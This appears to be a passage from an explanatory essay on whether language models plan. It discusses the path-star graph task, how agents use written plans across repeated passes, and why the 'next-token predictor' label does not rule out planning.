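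Hiding some of the correct earlier nodes during training also helped. In our example, suppose the model has to predict 3 without seeing 12. It can no longer look up the connection that begins at 12, but it can trace back from 5 through 18 to 3. This is a shorter version of what it must do to find 12. Frydenlund argues that the original task is hard because it gives the model no intermediate problems like this to learn from. Preventing the lookup rule is not strictly necessary, as long as training includes such problems in some other way.

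These remedies became less effective as the graphs grew, and the training data also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used a fixed set of 200,000 graphs, as Nagarajan and Bachmann had done. It reports worse results for two earlier methods than the original studies did, and attributes the gap to those studies generating new graphs for every batch. In his *FAQ* about the original work, Nagarajan accepts that the striking failure requires arms that do not branch, which one would not expect of natural language. The path-star task shows that next-token training can fail to teach a simple form of planning, but not that it usually does.

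### Which system is planning?

An agent, in the sense common in software, is a language model that a program runs repeatedly, giving it tools and returning their results. Asked to repair a program that fails its tests, an agent might write that it will reproduce the error, find the faulty function, change it and run the tests again. If a test still fails, it might write that the fault must be elsewhere and revise its list of steps. No single forward pass needs to predict more than a few words ahead, yet the text describes a later state in which the tests pass, and the agent appears to choose its edits to reach that state.

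An agent and a single forward pass are different systems, so the agent can plan the repair even if no single pass does. The agent includes the text it has written, which later passes take as input. Similarly, someone multiplying two long numbers on paper never holds the whole calculation in mind, but the person and the paper together complete it.

It is also easier to test whether an agent is using a plan. An experimenter can replace "change the function that reads dates" with "change the function that writes dates" in the agent's notes and see which function it edits next. If the agent follows the altered plan, the written plan affects its steps. If it edits the original function anyway, it may be relying on the rest of the text or on a plan in its activations, and the written plan may have had little effect on its steps. The outcome criterion requires a different experiment, such as introducing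 a second fault and checking whether the agent still gets the tests to pass.

A system can plan at one level without planning at another. In a conversation between two copies of Claude, each copy might plan the end of a sentence while it writes the beginning, even if neither has a plan for the conversation. Over dozens of messages, the conversation can then drift in a direction that neither copy planned. With the agent, a sequence of passes that each involve only short-range planning can carry out a long plan if they all use the same written list.

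An Astral Codex Ten essay argues that calling an AI a "next-token predictor" confuses how it was trained with how it works. The essay describes humans and AIs as products of nested processes. Evolution shaped the brain's learning methods, which in turn shaped how a person does arithmetic. Similarly, AI companies chose next-token prediction as a training method, and training produced the mechanisms inside the model. A model need not do anything that resembles guessing from word frequencies, just as a person working out a sum is not thinking about reproduction. The essay cites Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts the end of a line of text, which found that Claude tracks its position in the line with a helix-shaped representation in six dimensions. Nobody could have inferred this mechanism from the training objective.

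"Next-token predictor" can describe a model's training objective or the form of its output, and neither meaning implies that the model cannot plan. We can't infer from the training objective which mechanism a model uses, and the output has the same form however the model computes it. By the chain rule, even a system that planned a whole text in advance could produce it as a series of next-token probabilities.

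Understanding how a model learned can help predict which plans it will fail to make. Wang and colleagues explain that their transformers did not learn to combine routes because training loss is lowest when a model matches how often each next node appeared in the examples, and adding connections that the examples did not show would raise it. In the path-star task, supplying the correct earlier nodes made a lookup rule sufficient for every prediction but one. Frydenlund's models learned to trace an arm back from its target once some of those nodes were hidden, so next-token training affected how hard that method was to find but did not make it impossible.
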